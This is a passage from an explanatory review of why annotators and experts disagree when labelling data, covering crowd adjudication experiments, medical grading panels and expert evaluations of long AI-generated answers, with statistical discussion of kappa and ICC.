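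Training doesn't remove personal habits, though. On the same 500 VariErr pairs, the share of neutral labels ranged from 44% for one annotator to nearly 60% for another. Hong and colleagues also found people who gave the same kind of reason for different labels. In one example, two annotators both pointed out that the first sentence didn't mention something in the second, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. They read the sentences the same way and differed only over what the labels mean. An instruction to treat unmentioned facts as neutral would have prevented this disagreement, even among annotators who weren't linguists.

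Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that words such as "not," "few" and "most" accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variation in entropy between pairs in ChaosNLI. The figure could be higher elsewhere, because the study used a fairly simple automatic tagger and ChaosNLI contains only pairs that had already divided raters. But it suggests that most of these disputes don't come from mishandling such words, so a logician would have little to correct. For everyday language, clearer labels or an unambiguous sentence will often resolve more disagreement than a specialist could.

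### Whether language models reproduce the split

If a model could predict how people divide, a developer would need to collect many fewer labels. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that write out their reasoning before answering. It compared the probability each model assigned to each label with the share of ChaosNLI annotators who chose that label. On the MultiNLI pairs, reasoning brought six of the seven models closer to the human split, but made five of the seven less likely to choose the majority label.

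The researchers then gave each model reasoning written by other models. This reasoning explained 99% of the variation in how often the models chose the majority label. It explained only 9% of the variation in how far their probabilities were from the human split; which model was answering explained 83%. The reasoning therefore determined the models' first choice but had little influence on how they spread probability over the alternatives.

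Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that models can get worse at predicting disagreement when they are trained to reason with rewards for answers a computer can check. Models trained on human feedback, however, predicted disagreement better when prompted to reason step by step.

Asking several models doesn't reproduce the human spread either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine models with ChaosNLI's 100 human labels. On the third of the pairs where people agreed most, about 19% of the models' votes would have had to change to match the human shares. On the third where people agreed least, 35% would have had to change. Some mismatch is expected with only nine votes. If people split 50–30–20 over the three labels, nine randomly chosen people would be off by about 18% on average.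 The models were off by roughly twice that on the most divisive pairs, so agreement among them is poor evidence that people would agree.

Models predict human disagreement better when they learn from the full split of labels instead of the majority label. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a small model both ways and tested it on new pairs. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.49 with majority labels and 0.64 with the full split. About ten labels per training pair gave most of the improvement in matching the vote shares, but predicting which pairs would divide people took 20 to 50 labels.

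These results may understate what models can now do. Chen and colleagues tested open models from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable.

### What "inherent" can mean

In their title, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the disagreements inherent, but their experiment showed only that they persist among crowd workers who follow brief instructions. Different raters or instructions might reduce them. AmbiEnt's crowd workers mostly agreed once the wording was clear, and VariErr's annotators withdrew some of their own labels when they looked again. In the terms used earlier, the uncertainty is irreducible relative to more ratings of the same kind, but a different question might reduce it.

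Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light. Researchers have long disagreed over whether the task should define precisely which inferences count or record the ones people naturally make. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski prefer the latter because they want models to learn how people interpret language in daily life. They accept that a stricter approach might control some of the disagreement, but think it would make the task less natural. Their choice is reasonable for their purpose, since a rule that made everyone give the same label would hide the differences they wanted to study.

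A developer checking whether an AI summary is faithful to its source may well prefer a strict rule, such as that the second sentence follows only if it must be true whenever the first is. Under this rule, the parachute pair becomes neutral, because a person can glide with a parachute without falling to safety. But the rule doesn't settle whether John and Anna are a couple, because applying it requires knowing which meaning of "married" the speaker intended.

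## What discussion between raters resolves

VariErr's annotators read one another's reasons but could not reply. In a discussion, raters can also mention a word that someone missed, correct a misremembered rule or ask what a colleague meant. This makes discussion a rough test of why they disagree. A disagreement caused by an oversight should end once someone points out the oversight, while one caused by different values may continue even after the raters understand one another. Adjudication is any procedure in which raters review a disagreement, usually by discussing it, and try to agree on one label.

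The test fails if raters give up on a question that has an answer, or if they agree on the wrong answer.

### Crowd workers who could vote "irresolvable"

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements crowd workers can settle by talking. They recruited 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. Sarcasm has no formal definition. In the other, workers decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. This task has official guidelines, and the researchers had correct answers for 25 of its 40 sentences.

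The experiment had four stages, which began an hour apart.

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the words that supported each label, and predicted whether other people would agree.
2. Software put the workers into groups of three, in which one person disagreed with the other two. Everyone had to write at least one comment in a group chat to explain their label.
3. The workers read one another's comments and each wrote at least one more. Then they voted privately for either of the two labels or for "irresolvable", and chose reasons for the disagreement from a list.
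4. They saw how the others had voted and explained why they thought the group had or hadn't settled the matter.

The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone in the group voted for the same one of the two labels. They began with 418 groups and dropped 110 because too few members stayed or the lone dissenter left. Of the remaining 308 groups, 206 had two workers against one. In the other 102, one member of the majority had left, so the discussion was one against one.

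The private vote and the "irresolvable" option let workers keep disagreeing. But workers also had a reason to vote alike, because the researchers offered a bonus of 50 cents for each case in which the whole group voted for the correct answer.

### Which disagreements stayed open

Schaekermann and his co-authors used logistic regression to find out which factors went with agreement. If *p* is the probability that a group resolves its disagreement, the model is

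log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here each *x* is a factor, such as the share of the group that chose a particular reason, and a negative *b* means the factor makes agreement less likely. The researchers then fitted a second model to the groups that agreed on a sentence with a known answer, to see which factors made the agreed label more likely to be correct.

| Reason the workers gave | Whether the group agreed | Whether the agreed label was correct |
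|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on personal taste | Less likely (−2.16) | No clear effect |
| People define the concept differently | Less likely (−1.45) | No clear effect |
| The text contains contradictory evidence | Less likely (−1.48) | No clear effect |
| The text lacks context | No clear effect | More likely (2.91) |
| Someone with more expertise might see more | No clear effect | Less likely (−3.89) |
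| The text has details that are easy to miss | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Suppose a group would otherwise have a 50% chance of resolving its disagreement. The first model estimates that this chance drops to 10% if all members say the answer depends on taste, and to 19% if they all attribute the disagreement to a vague definition or contradictory evidence.

This fits the idea that whether discussion resolves a disagreement depends on its cause, but the workers gave these reasons after they had talked and voted. A group may have called a question a matter of taste because it had just failed to agree. The figures are therefore more useful for describing the disagreements that stayed open than for predicting which ones will. A developer who wants to choose items for review in advance would need to collect raters' reasons before they talk.

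The type of task mattered less than the researchers expected. Workers disagreed more about sarcasm in a review (average vote entropy of 0.85 bits) than about a sentence on a place (0.61 bits). But when the model included the reasons, groups were no less likely to settle a dispute about sarcasm. Some of those disputes came from oversights. One worker wrote, "After rereading, I realize the whole review is a joke."

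### Agreement on the wrong answer

Discussion made workers more accurate. To check that the talking was responsible, the researchers ran two smaller versions of the experiment without it. In one, 24 workers labelled the texts again. In the other, 26 workers saw how their group had split and then labelled the texts again. Neither group did detectably better than workers had done on their first attempt. Workers who had discussed the sentences did better than both groups and better than the first attempts, as measured by F1 on the sentences with known answers.

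The two comparison groups had so few workers that the researchers could have missed a small benefit from a second look. They also left out every vote for "irresolvable" because such votes were neither right nor wrong, and this may have removed some of the hardest cases. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the arguments helped and that just telling workers about a disagreement was not enough.

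The exception was groups in which workers said that someone with more expertise might notice something in the text that they did not. These groups weren't detectably less likely to agree, but when they did agree, they were more likely to be wrong. This is the most important result for deciding when to call an expert. In the second model, a three-person group that would otherwise have a 90% chance of agreeing on the correct label has a 71% chance if one member gives this reason and a 16% chance if all three do.

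The size of this effect is very uncertain. The coefficient is −3.89 with a standard error of 1.95, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.7 to almost zero. If the true value is near zero, the 90% would barely change even if all three workers gave the reason. The researchers also used an automatic procedure to choose which factors to keep, which tends to make the remaining factors look more significant than they are. Judging the sentences also depended more on reading the guidelines carefully than on professional knowledge.

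The effect could still be real, because discussion can spread what one member knows to the rest of the group but can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Suppose that one lay rater in twenty knows that the two medicines in Item A interact. A group of three then includes such a person only 14% of the time. The other groups can only exchange guesses, and if they agree that the answer is safe, the item will look settled and may never reach a pharmacist. A developer who keeps only the final label also discards the workers' own statement that they didn't know enough to judge.

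### Written arguments and live chat

A live discussion requires several people to be online at once. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) had earlier tried a cheaper method in which the workers never meet. A worker labels a sentence and writes a reason, then reads a counterargument from an earlier worker and may change their answer. The task was again to decide whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a place. Its rules are not obvious. A sentence that calls someone the president of Botswana counts as showing that they lived there, but a sentence that says someone worked in a place does not.

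Workers who only labelled the sentences were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for those who went through all the steps. Workers who had to give reasons were right 66% of the time before reading any counterargument, so more than half of the gain came before that step. Writing a reason may make people more careful, although less careful workers may have been more likely to drop out of the longer task.

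On these sentences, labels from more than three or four workers hardly changed the result, and majority voting stayed at about 58%. The full MicroTalk system reached 84% for the same money. It accepted only workers whose written reasons were fairly complex, because these workers gained more from reading counterarguments. Much of the uncertainty that was irreducible with more votes was therefore reducible for someone who could also collect arguments from the same crowd.

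However, the correct answer for all 20 sentences was yes, the person had lived in the place. Anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised their accuracy, whether or not their reasoning improved.

In an early version, almost as many workers gave up a correct answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good one. Drapeau and colleagues then wrote some of the counterarguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments. About the same share of changes led to the correct answer, so the better-written arguments also drew more people away from it. Accuracy was 80% with the better-written arguments and 71% with the workers' own, but this difference could be due to chance.

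*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who disagreed and let them reply to each other in a live chat. The researchers also rewrote the guidelines as five short, named rules that workers could cite, and trained workers to recognise a good argument. On 23 difficult sentences about where people lived, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when other workers used MicroTalk's method on the same sentences.

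In a second task, 12 workers had to choose the word that was related to at least one positive clue and to none of the negative clues. Their average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. In a training example, the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed". "Business" is too close to "corporation", and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is "card". Workers would have little reason to keep disagreeing once someone pointed out the second meaning of "knot".

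That task shows how well discussion works when participants can check the solution to every disagreement themselves. The researchers wrote each puzzle to have one best answer and confirmed with expert testers that it did. None of the puzzles resembled Item B, which might have no correct answer, or Item A, for which the workers would have needed outside knowledge.

When the researchers read the chats about places, they judged that workers had changed their minds because of an argument in 79% of cases and because they had learned a rule in 18%. However, a discussion took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds to read a counterargument and reconsider. The researchers recommend live chat only for the hardest items or for high-stakes decisions.

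### Choosing between discussion and more context

Discussion is wasted on raters who all lack the same piece of information. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, therefore tried to decide item by item whether raters needed more context or a discussion. Their workers rated items on a scale, but instead of giving one number, each marked the lowest rating *l* and the highest rating *u* that they would accept. An item's ambiguity is the average width of these ranges, *u* − *l*. Its disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap. For raters *i* and *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement of *i* with *j* is

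overlap / (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ) − (*u*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ)

The second term is roughly the overlap we would expect if *j*'s range were placed at random. The disagreement score sums these values for each rater, averages the sums across raters and reverses the sign.

Suppose one rater accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.4 and another anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Each is fairly sure, so the ambiguity is 0.2, but their ranges don't overlap, so the disagreement is also 0.2. If both raters accept anything from 0.1 to 0.9, they are unsure but don't disagree, so the ambiguity is 0.8 and the disagreement is −0.2.

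The researchers tried this on 50 pairs of words, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 online comments, which they rated for toxicity. For context, they added a sentence using each word, or the comment that the writer was replying to. In the discussions, two or three workers wrote a guideline to prevent similar disagreements, rather than agreeing on a label. New workers then rated the items using these guidelines.

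On the most ambiguous tenth of the items, context reduced ambiguity by 21% for words and 26% for comments. On the most disputed tenth, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for words and 11% for comments. Part of each reduction is probably regression to the mean, because these were the five most extreme items of each kind. Regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation, because it would have affected both treatments, but only context significantly reduced ambiguity in the first group and only the guidelines significantly reduced disagreement in the second.

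When Chen and Zhang applied the guidelines to all the items, they found no significant effect on either measure. They also simulated a system that treated only the most uncertain items, giving each the remedy that suited it. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell slightly, but not significantly. The evidence for matching the remedy to the item therefore comes only from the most extreme tenth of items.

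Less disagreement here doesn't mean that the ratings were better. One group wrote a rule that statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic. Raters who follow it will agree more about comments on policy, but they would also agree more under the opposite rule.

### Specialists who discuss eye photographs

Doctors often adjudicate when they need reliable labels to test an AI system. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs of the retinas of people with diabetes, which can damage the retina's blood vessels and cause blindness. They used a five-step scale from no retinal disease to its most advanced form. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed.

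The specialists' final grade differed from their earlier majority vote on 113 photographs, or 6%. In 97 of these, discussion made the grade more severe. After discussion, they found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. A majority vote would have missed 25 of them (12%), and each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26%.

Many of the initial disagreements were about things one rater could point out to another, such as whether a tiny dot was a bulge in a blood vessel or dust on the camera lens. The majority vote of three general ophthalmologists differed from the specialists' final grade on 193 photographs. A specialist's later review suggested why: in 69 cases the general ophthalmologists had missed one of the tiny bulges, in 39 they had disagreed about a mark that might be an artefact, and in 30 about whether a spot was a bulge or a small bleed. These look like expert-resolvable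 items, although even the specialists had needed one another's help.

Other disagreements were about the scale. The specialists found that the official definitions didn't settle, for example, whether a photograph with many bleeds showed moderate or severe disease. They resolved many of these cases by agreeing on more precise definitions. Some had also been using a different distance from the centre of the retina to decide whether certain deposits required a referral. Stating the distance ended that disagreement, and any careful reader of the protocol could have stated it. But where the specialists had to draw a new line between two grades, another panel might have drawn it elsewhere.

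"Missed" is the right word only if the final grades were correct, and the researchers didn't check those grades against what later happened to the patients. They do have some indirect evidence from neural networks that they trained to detect mild or worse disease in photographs of increasing resolution. When the researchers used the discussed grades as the answer key, sharper images raised the networks' score (the chance of ranking a diseased eye above a healthy one) from 0.952 to 0.984. With the majority vote as the key, the score rose by less than 0.01. This suggests that discussion made the grades better reflect small details that were really in the photographs.

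The procedure continued until everyone agreed, so no photograph could remain expert-divided. The study shows what discussion can correct, but not how many disagreements the specialists would have left unresolved if allowed to.

### Specialists who were free to disagree

In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists separately assign 1,920 half-minute segments of patients' sleep recordings to one of five stages, such as waking or dreaming sleep. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the segments. The researchers chose 30 of these for a face-to-face discussion with no time limit. The technologists could declare a case irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30.

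With only 30 cases, the true share of irresolvable disagreements could still be almost one in ten. The technologists had to assign one stage to each segment even if the patient changed stages during it, and this was among the most common reasons for disagreement. They could agree on which stage to record, but the segment still contained both. Another common reason was that they had set their screens to different scales, so the same wave looked larger to one than to another. Three of the 30 cases needed no separate discussion because they followed from a decision about an earlier segment.

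In a larger study, *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), 36 experts adjudicated 4,543 cases of the same kind, and some disagreements remained. The experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the recordings, and the clarity of the guidelines affected both whether the experts disagreed at first and whether they could resolve the disagreement. Some of the disputes mattered clinically, because adjudication changed some of the measurements that doctors use to choose a treatment.

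Medical researchers still use adjudication routinely, but differ in how much of it they report. For *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026), a medical physicist and a resident physician separately judged whether 163 pairs of medical images matched. They agreed on 151 and settled the other 12 by discussion, and the paper gives both figures. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of AI models on difficult cases from real patients, reports only the final grades from a panel of 19 physicians, who settled disagreements "by discussion and majority view". The physicians were checking grades that one orthopaedic surgeon had already given, which may have made them less likely to reach a different judgement.

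### Persuasion or conformity

If raters change their labels only to fit in, discussion will make items that divide experts look settled. Schaekermann and colleagues tested for this in 136 of their groups that began with two workers against one, comparing how many adopted the original majority's label with how many did not. The two outcomes were about equally common (the reported test statistic implies a split of 73 to 63, but not which outcome was more common), and the researchers concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink.

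This test is too weak to support that conclusion, because it counts the groups that sided with the dissenter together with those that never agreed. If 68 groups adopted the majority's label, 60 stayed divided and 8 adopted the dissenter's, the test would show an even split of 68 to 68. Yet the majority's label would have won in 68 of the 76 groups that agreed, or nearly 90%.

A high rate of majority wins would not prove conformity either. If each worker is independently right 70% of the time, the majority in a two-to-one split is also right 70% of the time, so a discussion that always found the truth would side with the majority in 70% of those splits. To detect conformity, a researcher would have to show that majorities win even when they are wrong.

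Other results from the experiment are modest evidence against conformity. Workers who learned how their group had split, but read no arguments, did not become more accurate, although some may have followed correct majorities and others wrong ones, leaving average accuracy unchanged. Groups split two against one were also less likely to agree than groups split one against one, even though a lone dissenter should feel more pressure when facing two people. But it is harder to get three people to vote alike than two. Groups in which one person did most of the talking agreed more often, and their agreed labels were more often correct, as one would expect if the person who talked most usually had the better argument.

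The sleep technologists' results are harder to interpret. Across all 1,920 segments, the third technologist agreed with the majority about as well as the other two did. But on the 30 cases they discussed, the third technologist's original labels matched the final decisions hardly better than chance (kappa 0.02), compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the others. Perhaps the third technologist's screen settings had hidden something in these recordings, or that person gave way more easily. The three decided face to face, so no private vote showed whether everyone was convinced.

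Outsiders can sometimes learn from a discussion they took no part in, which social pressure alone would not explain. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care professionals saw which difficult cases they had got wrong. Those who also saw the specialists' discussions of the cases better understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis.

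A stronger test is to give the same items to separate groups. If members just follow the initial majority, groups with different initial majorities will settle on different labels, whereas a good argument should lead them to the same one. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared four panels of retina specialists, who discussed photographs remotely, with a panel that met in person. The remote panels' grades closely matched the in-person panel's, with kappas from 0.92 to 0.96. This is encouraging, but a high kappa over a whole set can hide differences on its few disputed photographs, and panels with the same training may share the same mistakes.

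Existing data are enough to run this test on crowd workers. Schaekermann and his co-authors had up to 16 separate groups discuss each of the ten most ambiguous texts in both tasks, and published every vote and chat message.

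## How far experts agree about long AI-generated answers

The retina specialists and sleep technologists chose one label from a list of five. An expert judging a long AI answer has to combine many smaller judgements, because some claims may be wrong, something important may be missing, and parts may be irrelevant or hard to follow. In *AI Consilium*, a test of AI-written second opinions on difficult medical cases, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) therefore score eight qualities separately, including whether the opinion uses the facts of the case correctly, puts the main problems first and recommends safe treatment. They also point out that when two doctors' opinions differ, it isn't always possible to establish objectively which was more accurate.

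Many studies nevertheless ask experts only which of two answers is better.

### Agreeing on every fact but preferring different answers

In an invented example, a tenant asks an AI system how to recover a deposit, and two housing lawyers compare two answers. The lawyers agree that every statement in both answers is true, that the first answer is complete but full of jargon, and that the second is easy to follow but omits the court fee. Both give the first answer 10 out of 10 for completeness and 4 for clarity, and the second 7 for completeness and 9 for clarity.

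If a lawyer gives completeness a weight of *w*, their overall score for an answer is

*w* × completeness + (1 − *w*) × clarity

One lawyer cares more about completeness, gives it a weight of 0.7, and scores the first answer 8.2 and the second 7.6. The other gives it a weight of 0.3, scores them 5.8 and 8.4, and prefers the second. The answers tie at a weight of 0.625, so people prefer the first answer only if they give completeness more weight than that.

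Learning more housing law wouldn't change either lawyer's preference, although learning more about the tenant might. The lawyers would also agree if one answer were better in both respects, because they would then prefer it however they weighted the two. How often experts agree therefore depends on which answers they compare.

### The reasons experts gave in 2023

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) found real cases of this kind in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The questions came from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. For each question, experts saw either two answers by people or one by a person and one by GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. They chose the better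 answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why, which took 15 to 30 minutes. The study collected 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers.

In the four fields with more than one expert, Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. If the experts chose the first and second answers about equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means two experts agreed on 70% of questions, and 0.65 means they agreed on about 83%. But each field had only 20 questions. With two experts, a measured kappa of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.8, so the differences between fields may be due to chance.

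The experts' written reasons are more informative. One question was how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to ocean waves running into each other. A physics expert rejected this answer because sound waves are a different type. Another preferred it because the comparison made the explanation easier to picture. Xu and colleagues don't think either expert in such a case has judged badly.

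They also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Experts based their decision on completeness 12 times and crowd workers 6 times, while crowd workers more often based theirs on conciseness or specific detail. The two groups had judged different questions, which may explain part of the gap. But in both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow. A physicist can check the accuracy of an explanation better than a lay reader can, but is no better at judging whether a lay reader will understand it.

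### Near-experts and deep experts

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, March 2026) studied much longer answers. Five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, read research reports that AI systems had written with citations to scientific papers. Two experts ranked each set of three reports on the same question, with ties allowed, and each ranking took about 45 to 50 minutes. Across 600 pairs of reports, the two experts agreed on the winner or on a tie 55.0% of the time, only slightly more often than the experts in MultiPref did.

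Many of these disagreements were mild, with one expert calling a tie and the other choosing a winner. The paper says that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit. That can't be right, since even half credit for every disagreement, 45% of comparisons, would raise agreement only to 77.5%. If the 82.9% actually reflects full credit, the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons.

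The researchers then asked the experts to judge four criteria separately, in two settings. Four of the experts served as near-experts, picking existing questions close to their own field. All five served as deep experts, writing questions on topics they knew very well and judging the reports that answered them. An automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports. Only one expert judged each report, so the table shows how often the expert and the automatic judge favoured the same report, not how often two experts did.

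| Criterion | Near-expert and judge agree | Deep expert and judge agree |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the paragraphs address the question | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall: the report covers the necessary points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision: the cited sources support the claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall: every claim has full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 66.7% | 58.7% |

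Citation recall fell by 10 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations of how much support a claim needs. The judge also correctly predicted which report near-experts would prefer overall 65.0% of the time, compared with 57.3% for deep experts. The researchers conclude that automatic judges can stand in for a general researcher but not yet for a deep expert.

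The figures support this conclusion only weakly. There were 60 comparisons in the near-expert setting and 75 in the deep-expert setting, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. On relevance, the judge agreed more with the deep experts. The settings also used different questions, and the researchers replaced one of the AI systems and added the mathematician in the second. The deep experts had written their own questions, so they knew exactly what they wanted from an answer, which is different from knowing more about the subject.

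A follow-up gives better evidence that the two settings differ. The researchers returned 20 reports to the experts and highlighted 151 passages where expert and judge had disagreed about relevance. The experts could keep their label, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. In both settings they kept their own label only about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's label more often, and deep experts more often called the difference subjective. This result was statistically significant, but the test treated the passages as independent even though they came from only a few people. Near-experts may have switched because the judge's reasons were good, or because they didn't know enough to dispute them.

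### Why more expertise can lower agreement

The pharmacists who noticed a patient's kidney complaint disagreed more than the lay raters, who had missed it. With long answers, deep experts may also have to weigh one flaw against another. Suppose one AI report omits a major topic and another relies on a study that later research has overturned. Near-experts notice only the omission, so they all prefer the second report. Deep experts notice both flaws, and they split evenly if half of them think the omission is worse and half think relying on the overturned study is worse.

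Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall rankings with that expert's scores on the separate criteria and found signs that experts weighted the criteria differently. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. But no two deep experts judged the same report, so the study can't show that deep experts agree less with one another than near-experts do.

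Asking experts how they weigh criteria may not be enough to reproduce their judgements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts who had scored business proposals described the criteria they used. The researchers then adapted a small language model to imitate each expert. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about that person's background lowered the model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. The experts may have been unable to put all their reasoning into words. However, they wrote the descriptions after scoring the proposals, and a stronger model might have made better use of them.

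### How averaging raises the reported figure

Some studies report much higher agreement. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, September 2026), 16 AI models and 60 doctors wrote reports on 60 real patients' cases, with diagnoses, herbal prescriptions and advice. Five senior specialists scored nine aspects of each report from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written it. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), ranged from 0.748 for instructions on taking the prescription to 0.940 for the Western diagnosis.

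These figures describe the average of five experts' scores. Let *B* be the variance that comes from real differences between reports, and *E* the variance in a single score that comes from differences between raters and random error. Then

ICC for one rater = *B* / (*B* + *E*)

ICC for the average of *k* raters = *B* / (*B* + *E*/*k*)

Averaging reduces the rater variance because harsh and generous scores partly cancel out. If *B* and *E* are equal, the ICC is 0.50 for one rater and 0.83 for the average of five, although the experts disagree just as much in both cases. With 50 raters, the average would have an ICC of 0.85 even if one rater's ICC were only 0.10.

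The two formulas together give the Spearman–Brown formula, which converts a panel's figure into the figure for one rater:

ICC₁ = ICCₖ / (*k* − (*k* − 1) ICCₖ)

For the Western diagnosis, the formula gives 0.940 / (5 − 4 × 0.940), or 0.76. The table applies it to five of the nine aspects. The last two columns cover only the reports that doctors wrote.

| Aspect of the report | All reports, average of five | All reports, one expert | Doctors' reports, average of five | Doctors' reports, one expert |
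|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.940 | 0.76 | 0.824 | 0.48 |
| Traditional Chinese diagnosis | 0.931 | 0.73 | 0.847 | 0.53 |
| Medical advice | 0.904 | 0.65 | 0.766 | 0.40 |
| Choice of herbs | 0.876 | 0.59 | 0.667 | 0.29 |
| Instructions for taking the prescription | 0.748 | 0.37 | 0.643 | 0.26 |

The panel's figure shows how closely the average scores of another five experts would match these averages. A developer who plans to have one expert rate each answer needs the single-rater figure, which is much lower. Averaging also affects comparisons with automatic judges. The judges in the study by Chi and colleagues matched the average of the two counselling raters better than the raters matched each other on whether a response endorsed the user's interpretation. The researchers warn that such a result doesn't mean the judges outperformed the raters.

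### Answers of very unequal quality

The values in the table's last column are lower than those in its third, even though the same five experts used the same scale throughout, so the difference must come from the reports. Some of the AI models performed very badly. One gave the same diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, including to a patient with kidney disease and one whose breast cancer had spread. Experts can easily agree that such reports deserve low scores, which raises *B* without making the experts any better at judging two competent reports.

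The scores for instructions on taking the prescription show the effect most clearly. The panel's ICC was 0.645 for the AI reports alone and 0.643 for the doctors' reports alone, but 0.748 for all of them together. Several models scored more than a point higher than the doctors here, so combining the groups added a large difference that every expert could see.

Experts comparing two answers also agree more when the answers differ more in quality. In Hwang and colleagues' study of six systems, experts agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing the best system with the worst, but only 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers who compared drafts of scientific literature reviews in their own fields agreed 86.1% of the time on which draft was the more useful starting point. The drafts differed greatly in quality, and those by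 people won 77% of the decisive comparisons with AI drafts. The high agreement therefore shows that experts can recognise a much better review, but not that they would agree about two good ones.

### What a rubric can and cannot do

The specialists in Chinese medicine also had a detailed rubric and could consult the patient's original record, including the diagnosis and prescription from the consultation. This meant they were partly comparing each report with a shared answer key, which probably increased agreement most for diagnoses, where the record gives a definite answer and agreement was highest. But Xie and colleagues didn't have anyone score the reports without the rubric and record, so nobody can tell how much these contributed to the agreement. Agreement that a prescription fits accepted practice also doesn't show that it would help the patient.

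Written criteria don't always produce agreement. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), three medical students rated each of 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay. They had definitions for every label, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.35 for whether the response answered the question, 0.22 for whether it used evidence from the patient's notes, and 0.16 for whether it used general medical knowledge. Qualified clinicians might have agreed more.

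The number of labels also affected agreement. On whether a response answered the question, the students could choose "yes", "partially" or "no", and all three chose the same label for 40.2% of responses. When Soni and Demner-Fushman counted "partially" as "yes", unanimity rose to 75.7%. Merging the labels this way hides the students' disagreement over whether a response was complete, which may be what a developer needs to know. On general knowledge, merging labels raised unanimity only from 45.0% to 49.2%.

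### When the question is whether an answer is cautious enough

Experts can disagree even when they judge a single quality with a yes or no. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026), a physician deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from the HealthBench collection. Four AI models then replied to the shortened conversations. A good reply would acknowledge that information was missing, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question.

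Two independent clinicians judged the same 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 74% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.47. The first clinician accepted 52% and the second 70%, which implies that the second was more lenient in 11 of the 13 disagreements. The clinicians therefore seem to have differed mainly in how much caution they required. Examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies might bring them closer together, but whoever chose the examples would first have to decide how cautious a reply should be.

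Some of the disagreement may also come from unsuitable items. By Afrasyab's own count, the 50 replies were based on 33 different shortened conversations, of which 14 were still answerable. Seven asked for rewriting or administrative help, where demanding medical caution makes little sense.

Four automatic judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the same replies, so all were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The stricter clinician rejected 26% of the replies that all four judges accepted, and the more lenient clinician rejected 16%.

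### Which parts of a long answer experts settle

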